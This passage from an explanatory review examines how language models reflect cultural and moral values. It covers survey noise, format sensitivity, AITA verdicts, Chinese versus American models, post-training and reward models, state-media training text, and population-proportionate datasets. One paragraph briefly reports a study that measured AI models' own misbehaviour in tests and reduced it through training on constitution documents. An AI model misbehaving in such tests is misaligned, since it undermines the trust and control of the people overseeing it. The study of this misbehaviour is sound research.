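| AceGPT-7B | Saudi Arabia and China | none | none | 4 of 9 |

Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, more than half the distance that Tao and colleagues measured between GPT-4o and Jordan. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of the 29 other wordings. A single set of coordinates for a model is therefore of little use without a margin of error.

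The ratio is less useful for judging whether models lean towards the West, because it divides noise by the spread between models. Suppose chance and wording together move each model's answer on homosexuality by 1.2 points out of 10, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 0.8. The ratio is 1.5, so the question fails the test. But national averages on this question have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so the same noise is only 0.57 times the spread between countries. If every model averaged about 9, noise of that size would not make any of them look like Jordan, which averages 1.3. The more alike the models are, the smaller the denominator and the higher the ratio, even if they all clearly lean the same way.

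Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that adding the two kinds of noise also makes the test strict. If chance and wording each contribute 0.6 points and are independent, their combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.85, whereas adding them gives 1.2. Averaging over several wordings would reduce the noise further.

All ten models placed on the map fell in its self-expression half. If noise alone had decided each model's half, the chance of this would have been 1 in 1,024. Models from the same company are not independent, but counting each of the seven companies once still gives 1 in 128. The friendly and combative tones tended to push models further towards self-expression and secular-rational values, so the neutral tone did not create the lean.

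The models' vertical positions don't show a shared lean in the same way. They run from −1.72 to 3.96, with some models on the traditional side and two of the small Chinese models far outside the usual range for countries.

Random noise is unlikely to push every model in the same direction, but a flaw in the questionnaire could. Nguyen and Ahmad asked every question in English and suspect that the lean reflects the survey method more than the training data. Another concern is that the results exclude two models. Llama3.1-8B refused all questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, which its developers adapted for Arabic, refused to answer on national pride. Without AceGPT, the results include no model aimed at the Middle East. Ruling out a fault in this survey requires evidence from other languages and other kinds of question.

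### Small changes in format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of a questionnaire's format with differences between countries, which avoids the problem of similar models. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international polls that people in 15 countries had answered. They changed the format without changing what the questions meant, by reversing the order of the options or asking for an option's full text instead of its number.

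The standard deviation between countries was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the format changes often had a larger effect. Each question had four options, so moving an answer one step changes its score by 0.33. A format change that moves about a third of the answers one step in the same direction therefore shifts the average by about one standard deviation between countries.

That makes it risky to call a model more British than German, but it matters less for questions on which countries are far apart. The standard deviation of 2.1 points on homosexuality equals about 0.23 on this scale, twice Khan and colleagues' benchmark.

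Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model that resembles a country on some cultural traits tends to resemble it on others. Grouping models and countries by only a few traits gave nearly random results. A model that shares Swedish views on divorce may therefore not share them on obedience, and "Western" is a poor summary of its views on the two subjects.

The available answers can also create a preference. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria. When Khan and colleagues let a model answer that it was indifferent, the main findings no longer held. Giving people the option to treat both groups equally had a similar effect in the driverless-car dilemmas.

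One alternative is to ask models about concrete choices. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) turns a survey question about the importance of religion into a decision about workplace policy. The paper uses scenarios because models often give neutral or cautious answers to direct questions. The method still forces a choice between two options, so it solves only part of the problem.

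### Fragile verdicts on AITA stories

AITA posts describe concrete conflicts, but a model's verdict can depend on how the story is told. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had an AI model write 11 altered versions of each. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged the stories.

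Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing a sentence, changed 7.5% of verdicts. That is within the range of 4% to 13% that changed when the models judged an unchanged story again. Rewriting the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3% of verdicts. In a third-person version of the doorstep quarrel from Scruples, for example, "the main person" would shut the door on the salesperson.

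Models also put more blame on narrators who added that most people they had talked to thought they had overreacted. Narrators who insisted that they had done nothing wrong often got a harsher verdict too.

Changing the instructions had the largest effect. In a separate test on 1,200 stories, van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the explanation before the verdict, moved the instructions to a different part of the prompt, or gave the story with no instructions. Verdicts under the structured formats agreed only 67.6% of the time, and a model gave the same verdict under all three procedures in 35.7% of cases. These rates probably exaggerate the instability on ordinary AITA posts. The sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, while the verdict on most forum posts is that the poster is not at fault. Human checkers also agreed on only 66.1% of a sample when sorting the free-form replies into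 verdicts.

Only the models read the rewritten posts, so the rewriting may explain some of the gap that Russo and colleagues found between models and AITA commenters.

A model's overall lean can be stable even if its verdicts on individual stories are not. If a new procedure changes 24 verdicts in 100, 12 in each direction, the model is as lenient as before. But if most of the changes go one way, its average leniency shifts, and a study that uses only one procedure can't detect this.

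### Chinese models with American answers

A real lean could come from general web text, purpose-built moral datasets, human raters or written principles. Jeripity Venkata suggests that self-help books, relationship forums and therapy transcripts teach models to give individualist advice, and that raters and users from individualist cultures then reward it. The audit of ten personal dilemmas didn't test these explanations.

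Moral datasets are the least likely source of the skew in current chatbots. They are tiny compared with the pre-training text, and even Delphi was hardly closer to English speakers than to people in several other regions. Separating the effects of the other three sources requires comparing models that differ in some of them but not others.

Chinese models provide one such comparison, because the companies, laws and presumably many of the raters differ from those in the United States. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from each country on the revised moral foundations questionnaire and on the WVS questions about which acts are justifiable. They compared the models' answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first survey and 5,200 for the second, roughly half Chinese and half American. Before comparing, they removed differences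 in how high or low each person or model tended to rate everything.

Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models they tested answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' answers were about 0.30 closer to Americans' on a similarity scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese-built models. The Chinese models even rated homosexuality slightly more justifiable than the American ones. In this comparison, the models answered in Chinese when matched with Chinese participants, so English prompts can't explain the whole skew.

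The moral foundations result is less clear, because even the average Chinese answer was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. Chinese participants' answers may have varied more, which would make any model look further from them. But Haslett and colleagues found that each of the 20 models tilted towards Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

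These results make it unlikely that American raters or company policies are the only cause. They fit the theory that models absorb American views from English web text, but they also fit the possibility that Chinese developers trained their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has alleged that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's models. Training on another company's model output can carry over the effects of that company's post-training as well as its web data. American and Chinese developers also train models to be harmless, which may explain why models rate care so highly. Removing the care questions shrank the gap on the moral foundations questionnaire by about a third.

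Chinese models differ from American ones on politics. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* compares models' ratings of political figures and links the differences to the models' region and language of origin. Part of the difference is deliberate. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* reports that Chinese rules require companies to restrict politically sensitive content. Companies can therefore change a model's answers on topics their government cares about and leave its answers about casual sex much as training produced them.

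### Before and after post-training

Comparing a model before and after post-training separates the effects of the two stages more directly. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a test by David Rozado in which most chatbots gave left-leaning answers to political questionnaires, while the same models before post-training were fairly neutral. This suggests post-training adds the political lean. But a model that has only learned to continue text may answer a questionnaire almost at random, and random answers average out near the centre. Its neutral score would then be weak evidence about the opinions in its training text.

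In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models changed during post-training. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on topics such as abortion and immigration and had GPT-4o classify the free-form answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and suitable answers. Bhatia and colleagues used two sets of examples that nobody had designed to teach values. In WildChat, which contains real conversations with an OpenAI model, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, 67% were supportive. The small Llama model shifted toward the most common kind of answer in whichever set it was trained on. With WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by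 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. With Alpaca, the share of supportive answers rose by 15 points.

The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers, one of which a rater preferred. Bhatia and colleagues say that it barely changed the models' values, but in their own figures two of the three methods raised supportive answers on climate change by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca's effect on immigration.

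The researchers have stronger evidence for why the changes were often small. In the two standard sets of ratings, the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed similar values and differed in style. When the researchers built pairs of answers with opposite views, one training method, direct preference optimisation, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. Another method left the model almost unchanged because it penalises any move away from the earlier version. Whether raters' values reach a model therefore depends on who the raters are, which answers they can choose between, and which training method is used.

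Post-training pushes some models towards individualism and others away from it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that the process made Llama more willing to put personal preferences ahead of cultural norms and had a similar but milder effect on Qwen. Post-training made DeepSeek and Mistral models follow norms more.

### What reward models favour

Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If liberal, educated raters caused the lean, reward models might favour the opinions of liberal, educated people.

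Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested this on seven open reward models with questions from Pew's polls of Americans. Each model scored every possible answer, and Elle converted the scores into percentages. For example, scores of 1, 0 and −1 become 67%, 24% and 9%. Elle then compared these percentages with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The reward models aligned most closely with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This doesn't fit the simple explanation based on liberal raters, or the liberal lean that Santurkar and colleagues found in chatbots. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, though less so for education than for age, income or party.

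The ranking doesn't show how large the differences are. Converting the reward models' scores to percentages may also favour groups whose opinions are evenly divided, because a model that gives all answers similar scores will produce nearly equal percentages. The models came from several developers and dated mostly from 2023, so they may not resemble the ones behind today's chatbots.

Reward models also carry over preferences from pre-training, because developers build them from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom"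 and a Gemma-based one to versions of "Love", even though the same developer had trained both on the same ratings.

Llama-based models gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships. This pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the underlying models before post-training.

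To see whether ratings could remove the gap, they trained pairs of reward models on identical data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the difference between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 comparisons, which was not enough for reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Another team's reward models, trained with a different method, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

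These results are good evidence that pre-training affects values and that human ratings don't simply replace them, but weaker evidence about the web as a whole. Llama and Gemma both come from American companies and learned from huge collections of mostly English text, yet their preferences differ. The choice of pages, the filtering or some other part of pre-training could explain the difference. The tests also used single words, so a preference for "freedom" doesn't show how a model would advise an only child who wants to move abroad.

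### State-influenced text

The clearest experiment on training text concerns government propaganda. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues took copies of the same Llama 2 model and gave each one extra pre-training on one of three kinds of Chinese text: government-scripted news articles, other state-controlled news on similar events, or ordinary web pages. They then gave all the copies the same kind of post-training in English.

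All three kinds of text made answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. After training on 6,400 of them, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The copies differed only in their training text, so the text must have caused the difference in their answers.

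Such text is already common in training data. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training collection that draws on Common Crawl, for long passages that matched state-coordinated news. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

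The researchers looked for similar effects in commercial models by asking them the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions on other subjects.

The pattern extends beyond China. In 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers, answers in that language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5 in 38 countries. The cross-country pattern is a correlation, and citizens' own opinions could explain some of it. Waight and colleagues also don't know how closely their extra training resembles what companies do.

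In the *Nature* study, switching to Chinese changed models' answers about the Communist Party, but in the tests of Chinese models it did little to make survey answers on morality more Chinese. The way text influences models may explain the difference. The *Nature* researchers expect the strongest effects when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats the same phrases and dominates a language that is otherwise scarce in the training data. Chinese state media do this when covering political leaders, but no institution does it to the same extent about whether a daughter may move away from her parents.

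Text from a country doesn't necessarily express its people's views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) finds that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web text available in Uyghur. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model, argues that Russian web pages about gay rights mostly repeat the state's position, whatever Russians think in private, because Russian law punishes public support for gay rights.

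### Values from written documents

Leading developers now also write down the values they want their models to have. OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company organised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's constitution sets out how its model Claude should act and why.

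Training on such documents can change a model's behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. Both kinds of text reduced misbehaviour in situations quite unlike the training material. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas did the same, cutting the model's own misbehaviour on one test to about zero. Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits. The experiments measured misconduct, so they don't show how much a written document changes a model's views on divorce or duty to parents.

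A document could still affect such views. A model trained to respect human agency may tell a newly married woman to make her own decision about her career, even if most of the advice in its pre-training text is to keep the peace with both families. Jeripity Venkata suggests that Anthropic's principles on autonomy influenced Claude's advice. But Claude's scores for individualism in the April 2026 audit were almost identical to those of GPT-5.4, whose developer has a different document. That points to something the two companies have in common, which could be similar web text, raters or ideas about what a helpful assistant should say.

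Researchers therefore can't infer a model's values from its web data alone. Two companies could train on the same pages and produce models that give different advice, while similar written principles could lead to the same advice even if the pages differed. To measure how much each source contributes, researchers would have to vary the text, the ratings and the written principles separately in otherwise identical models, then ask those models about the family quarrels common on AITA.

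## What broader data and country prompting have achieved

Attempts to correct the skew provide indirect evidence about its source. If a model improves when developers add ratings from more countries, the original data probably lacked those people's judgements. If it improves when the question simply names a country, the model had already learned something about that country's values but wasn't using it. Researchers have tried both, and have also trained models directly on survey answers.

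### Recruiting more people

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries rated chatbot answers. Participants first answered a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. They then held up to six conversations on subjects they chose, including two about their values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset links each rating to the profile of the person who gave it, so developers can see whose preferences a model would learn.

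According to the follow-up study *PRISM-X* (2026), the sample included groups of 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. These two countries therefore supplied about two-fifths of the participants. Everyone came from Prolific, an online work platform, and had to speak English, as in the 21-country D3CODE study. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

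Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that it matters which answers people are offered, as well as which people are asked. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, matched to each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Participants saw everyday requests to a chatbot and picked the best of four replies. Most sets included replies from opposite ends of one of the cultural map's two axes. For example, a traditional reply to someone struggling with a loss might mention the support of their faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

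People in all five countries differed widely in the replies they chose. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, almost all of them gave mainly secular and self-expressive replies, which matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. That figure is approximate because each participant saw only 20 requests. About 14 of these concerned the two axes, so a person's position on each axis rests on roughly seven choices, and someone who picked at random could easily look traditional or secular.

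The models' uniformity also limits what can be learned from ratings of their replies. When models wrote sets of four replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. A devout Brazilian who has to choose among four secular replies to a bereaved person can't express a preference for a religious one. Standard training methods therefore had trouble learning preferences along the map's two axes from PRISM, even though its participants were unusually varied, and recruiting more people would not have been enough to fix this. Asking a single model for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply to 60%, and models trained on choices between such replies learned much more about these preferences.

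Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. None of the five is in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa, where other studies have found some of the largest errors. The YouGov survey offered Indians only Hindi and English, which excluded people who speak only Tamil or Bengali. Projects that collect ratings online also miss people without internet access, about a quarter of the world's population by the International Telecommunication Union's 2025 estimate. World Values Survey interviewers can reach some of them at home.

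### A Japanese version of ETHICS

Researchers can avoid the language problem by building a dataset locally. For *JETHICS*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2025) hired workers on a Japanese platform to write 77,896 examples in Japanese, following the design of ETHICS. Some labels depend on local custom. The workers thought it unacceptable for one person to sing the theme song of *Anpanman*, a children's cartoon, at the end of a tearful graduation ceremony, but GPT-4o labeled it acceptable.

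Such disagreements were rare, as GPT-4o matched 94.3% of the commonsense labels in a test of 1,000 examples. This fits the idea of a shared core of easy judgements, but the dataset's design also favours agreement. As with ETHICS, the guidelines asked workers for clear-cut cases and discouraged divisive topics, which for JETHICS included abortion. The researchers also dropped examples on which the three or four workers checking a label were split. JETHICS therefore contains Japanese people's judgements but few questions that divide them, so it would be of little help on whether an eldest son must take in his widowed mother.

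A Llama model with extra training on Japanese text scored 87.2% on the commonsense part, compared with 80.4% for the original. The gain may reflect better fluency in Japanese as much as better knowledge of Japanese morals. Even GPT-4o seems to have misread some sentences, since it classified "shopping without leaving any child in the car in midsummer" as wrong.

### Naming the country

Country prompting, which asks a model to answer as a typical person from a named country would, is much cheaper than collecting new data. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared it with other ways of mentioning a country. They asked four models 101 World Values Survey questions for 13 country-language pairs, such as Jordan and Arabic or Kenya and English.

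The gap between a model's answer and the country's answers is scored from 0 to 1. If the options have an order, the gap is the average distance between the model's answer and each person's, divided by the largest possible distance. If the options have no order, the gap is the share of people whose answer differed from the model's. The table shows how much each wording reduced the gap, compared with asking in English without naming a country. A negative number means the gap grew.

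| Model | Starting gap | Local language only | "I am from..." | "Answer as if you are from..." | "How do you think someone from... would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.343 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.312 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.366 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.317 | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

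Changing the language alone had almost no effect or made the results worse. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models and about as well as role-play for Claude. It closed about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, though Gemini gave a usable answer only 79% of the time.

These figures understate how much information the models contain about each country's values, because each model gave only one answer per question. One answer cannot match the range of answers in a country whose people disagree, and a single verdict on a divided AITA thread has the same limitation.

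The gains were largest for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States. They were also larger on religion than on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4, for instance, failed to predict that Chinese people have unusually high trust in their institutions. The models had evidently learned that Jordanians are more religious than Britons, and needed only prompting to use that information. They lacked more detailed knowledge, such as how much people in each country trust the courts or the police.

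*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could write better prompts than people. It used five open models and the ten questions behind the cultural map. Without a country prompt, the models were on average 2.2 to 3.2 units from the countries on the map. Adding "You are a citizen of" and the country's name cut this to between 1.0 and 2.0. The software then rewrote the instruction repeatedly and kept the versions that brought a model closest to the countries' positions.

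The best version beat the handwritten prompt for four of the five models on countries left out of the tuning. Llama 4's average distance fell from 2.0 to 0.8, but Llama 3.3 did better with the handwritten prompt. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same map and models but named one of 234 occupations instead of a country. The answers varied a little between occupations but stayed in a broadly Western part of the map.

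### Simulating people instead of countries

Country prompts give everyone in a country the same description. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, instead start from individual people:

1. Take a real respondent's answers to the survey items behind the cultural map.
2. Turn each answer into a short description of what that person values.
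3. Ask a model to answer a different survey question as that person.
4. Repeat this for many people from the same country and combine the results.

The method predicted national averages more accurately than country prompts for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains in countries such as Ghana. But it requires survey responses from the population in question, so it can't help with populations that no survey has reached.

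The simulated answers were still too uniform. To widen their spread without moving the average, the researchers adjusted the probability *p* that a model gives to each option, whose position on the scale is *r*:

new probability ∝ *p*^(1/*T*) × e^(*βr*)

A value of *T* above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and *β* then shifts them to keep the average answer the same. With this correction, the spread of simulated answers came much closer to that of real answers. However, because each simulated person's average is fixed, the correction makes individual answers less predictable without making people's average views differ more. The added variety therefore may not reflect the disagreements that produced the spread in real answers.

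### The right average without the disagreement

Suppose 100 people in a country rate how acceptable it is to move an ageing parent into a care home, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Thirty answer 2, twenty answer 7 and fifty answer 10. The average is (30 × 2 + 20 × 7 + 50 × 10) ÷ 100 = 7. A model that answers 7 every time matches this average but represents only the twenty people who gave that answer, leaving out the thirty who object to care homes and the fifty who have no objection.

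A common way of scoring models rewards this behaviour. It gives each simulated person a score of 1 − (distance ÷ 9), where distance is the gap between their answer and the real person's, and 9 is the largest possible gap.

| | Share answering 2 | Share answering 7 | Share answering 10 | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 30% | 20% | 50% | 7.0 | 3.5 | |
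| Model that always answers 7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Model with the right proportions | 30% | 20% | 50% | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.60 |

The second model reproduces the country's disagreement but doesn't match views to the people who hold them, so its answers are off by 3.6 points on average. The model that always answers 7 is off by only 3.0. Unless a model can predict individuals well, it scores better by giving the same answer for everyone.

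In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 model to rate how important God is, from 1 to 10, on behalf of 63 demographic groups. It answered 7 for nearly all of them. That is close to the American average of 6.7, but it doesn't reflect the 39% of Americans who answer 10. It is plainly wrong for China, where the average is 2.8 and about half of people answer 1.

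### Training on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, not just the prompt. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang fine-tuned six small models on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. They then asked the models to answer as other respondents, described by country, age, education and similar traits. Training raised the closeness score by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100.

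Training also made the simulated people much more alike. On a 0-to-100 measure of how much answers differed between people from different countries, real respondents scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterwards. The number of different answer options used fell from 2.1–2.7 to 1.1–1.7, compared with 3.6 among real people. Asked how far they trusted people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time, although 53.8% of real respondents said they trusted them somewhat.

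The models were trained on data from only 280 people, which may have been too few for them to learn much about who disagrees with whom. A larger training set might preserve more variety, but the scoring would still favour safe answers.

*Cultural Misalignment* tested whether fine-tuning could help the groups that a model represents worst. For Bielik, a Polish model, these were five groups of Americans, such as men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The researchers trained Bielik on each group's most common answers to 236 non-religious questions, then tested it on the importance of God. Because the training examples included only these answers, they contained no disagreement within a group.

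The gap between Bielik's answers and real ones shrank by 16.8% for the five groups. It also shrank by about 10% for Slovaks, whose average of 6.4 is close to the American one, but grew by about 50% for Chinese groups. Training had raised Bielik's answers for almost everyone. Before training, the five groups it represented worst were all American, and afterwards they were all Chinese people over 50. The same method failed with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Training it on the answers of five Chinese groups widened its gap for those groups by 13.9%. These results come from a single question and three countries, but they show why an improvement for one group is weak evidence of the effect on others.

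### From survey answers to advice

None of these prompting and fine-tuning studies tested whether a model's advice improved along with its survey answers. Eren, Michalak and colleagues warn that a model that moves closer to a country on the cultural map may still behave inappropriately in open-ended conversation.

Some evidence supports their caution. In PRISM, participants first said how much they cared about qualities such as creativity or a match with their own values. They later rated how much the same qualities had mattered when they chose a model in conversation, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. These were preferences about chatbots, not moral judgements, but they suggest that people's answers to general questions are a poor guide to what they want in a particular exchange.

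Models also don't always use the information they have about a country. Someone asking for advice is more likely to mention being from Jordan than to ask what Jordanians think. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, telling GPT-5.4 where the user was from closed only 2% of the gap, while asking it to predict what people there think closed 21%. The smaller effect may be reasonable, since a user who mentions a country has not asked for its majority opinion.

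Survey answers and advice sometimes shift together. Predictions for India improved more in that test than those for most other countries, and the models in the audit of ten personal dilemmas adjusted their advice a good deal for Indian users, though much less for Nigerian ones.

Even a model that reproduced a country's survey answers perfectly could give advice that people there would reject, because the survey questions leave out the circumstances. A woman in Amman might tell an interviewer that divorce is never justifiable and still urge her sister to leave a violent husband. A model trained only on her survey answer might advise the sister to stay. To test whether a correction improves advice, researchers would have to show people in Amman or Lagos a model's answers to the same dilemma, with and without the correction, and ask which answer they would give to a relative.

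## Whether a moral dataset should mirror the world's population

Testing a model against the advice people in Amman or Lagos would give a relative assumes that the model ought to agree with them. Many critics of skewed data similarly assume that a moral dataset should mirror the world's population. Surveys can't show whether these assumptions are right, because they measure how people judge, not whose judgements ought to count.

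### The argument for a proportionate dataset

The argument for mirroring the world's population has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems affect nearly everyone.
2. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
3. Everyone's claim to a say is equal.
4. The judgements in a moral dataset should therefore come from the world's people in proportion to their numbers.

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) compares the second premise to the American slogan "no taxation without representation". By this argument, India should supply more than one in six judgements and the United States about one in 24.

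A dataset that mirrors the world's population would not fully satisfy people's claim to be heard. A random sample of 10,000 people could mirror the world, but the other eight billion would have had no say and no way to object to the result. A claim to be heard is closer to a claim to representation by authority than to the statistical representation that mirroring provides.

The second and third premises also have different implications. If people deserve a say because a decision affects them, those it affects most may deserve a larger say. A model's judgement of gay relationships, for example, affects gay people far more than it affects neighbours who disapprove of such relationships.

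### When the majority condemns a minority

In many countries, majorities say that homosexuality can never be justified. Suppose a dataset covers only three countries and uses the Pew figures for the share of people who call homosexuality wrong, which are 96% in Nigeria, 39% in the United States and 5% in Germany. The table weights each country by its approximate population, first counting everyone and then only adults.

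| | Everyone | Adults only |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 230 million | 115 million |
| United States | 340 million | 265 million |
| Germany | 84 million | 70 million |
| Combined share answering "wrong" | 55% | 48% |

If the dataset stores the majority's verdict, the label depends on whether children count towards a country's share. Baum calls this the problem of standing, and extends it to future generations and animals. Baum notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay people, so using adults' answers in place of children's may misrepresent the children.

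Even if a dataset keeps the whole distribution of answers, as Scruples does and as a defender of mirroring can propose in reply, the distribution alone doesn't determine what a chatbot should tell a 17-year-old who asks whether being gay is wrong.

Matching a dataset to the population can also reward persecution. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI system's values by changing who makes up society, even through genocide. A government that drove out a minority would also remove that minority's judgements from a dataset matched to the country's population.

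### Do less WEIRD models violate more rights?

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, looked for a conflict between cultural breadth and human rights in five models. They asked each model questions from the World Values Survey and ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched the model's. They correlated this ranking with measures of the five WEIRD traits in each country, so a higher correlation means the model's answers are closer to those of people in WEIRD countries.

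Next, a panel of three models classified each answer by whether it violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two models classified it as one. The panel's classifications under the Universal Declaration matched the researchers' hand classifications for 91% of a sample of 150 answers.

The table gives the average of each model's five correlations and the percentage of its answers that the panel counted as violations.

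| Model | Average correlation | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. Those figures match only the comparison with GPT-4. Under the Universal Declaration, Qwen did about as well as GPT-3.5, and BLOOM did 1.7 points worse. BLOOM did better than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters, though only by 0.1 points under the African one. Llama-3 is WEIRDer than Qwen but did worse than Qwen under all four documents.

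The numbers are also small. The rounding of the percentages suggests about 350 answers per model, so the largest gap under the Universal Declaration, between GPT-4 and BLOOM, is about 13 answers. Some of the answers counted as violations only reported an abuse, without committing or approving one. When asked how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the panel counted this against them.

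Other answers were clearly discriminatory. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But two of those three models are among the WEIRDer ones. The models also differ in age, size and post-training, and none of them was trained on a proportionate dataset, so the study can't show how such a dataset would affect a model's answers.

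The survey answers are better evidence of a conflict. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of New Zealanders say a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan, where most chose an answer between "never" and "always" justified. Tajikistan is an extreme case, since most national averages on this question are close together. Still, a dataset that mirrored opinion there would include many judgements that excuse violence against women.

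### A floor of human rights

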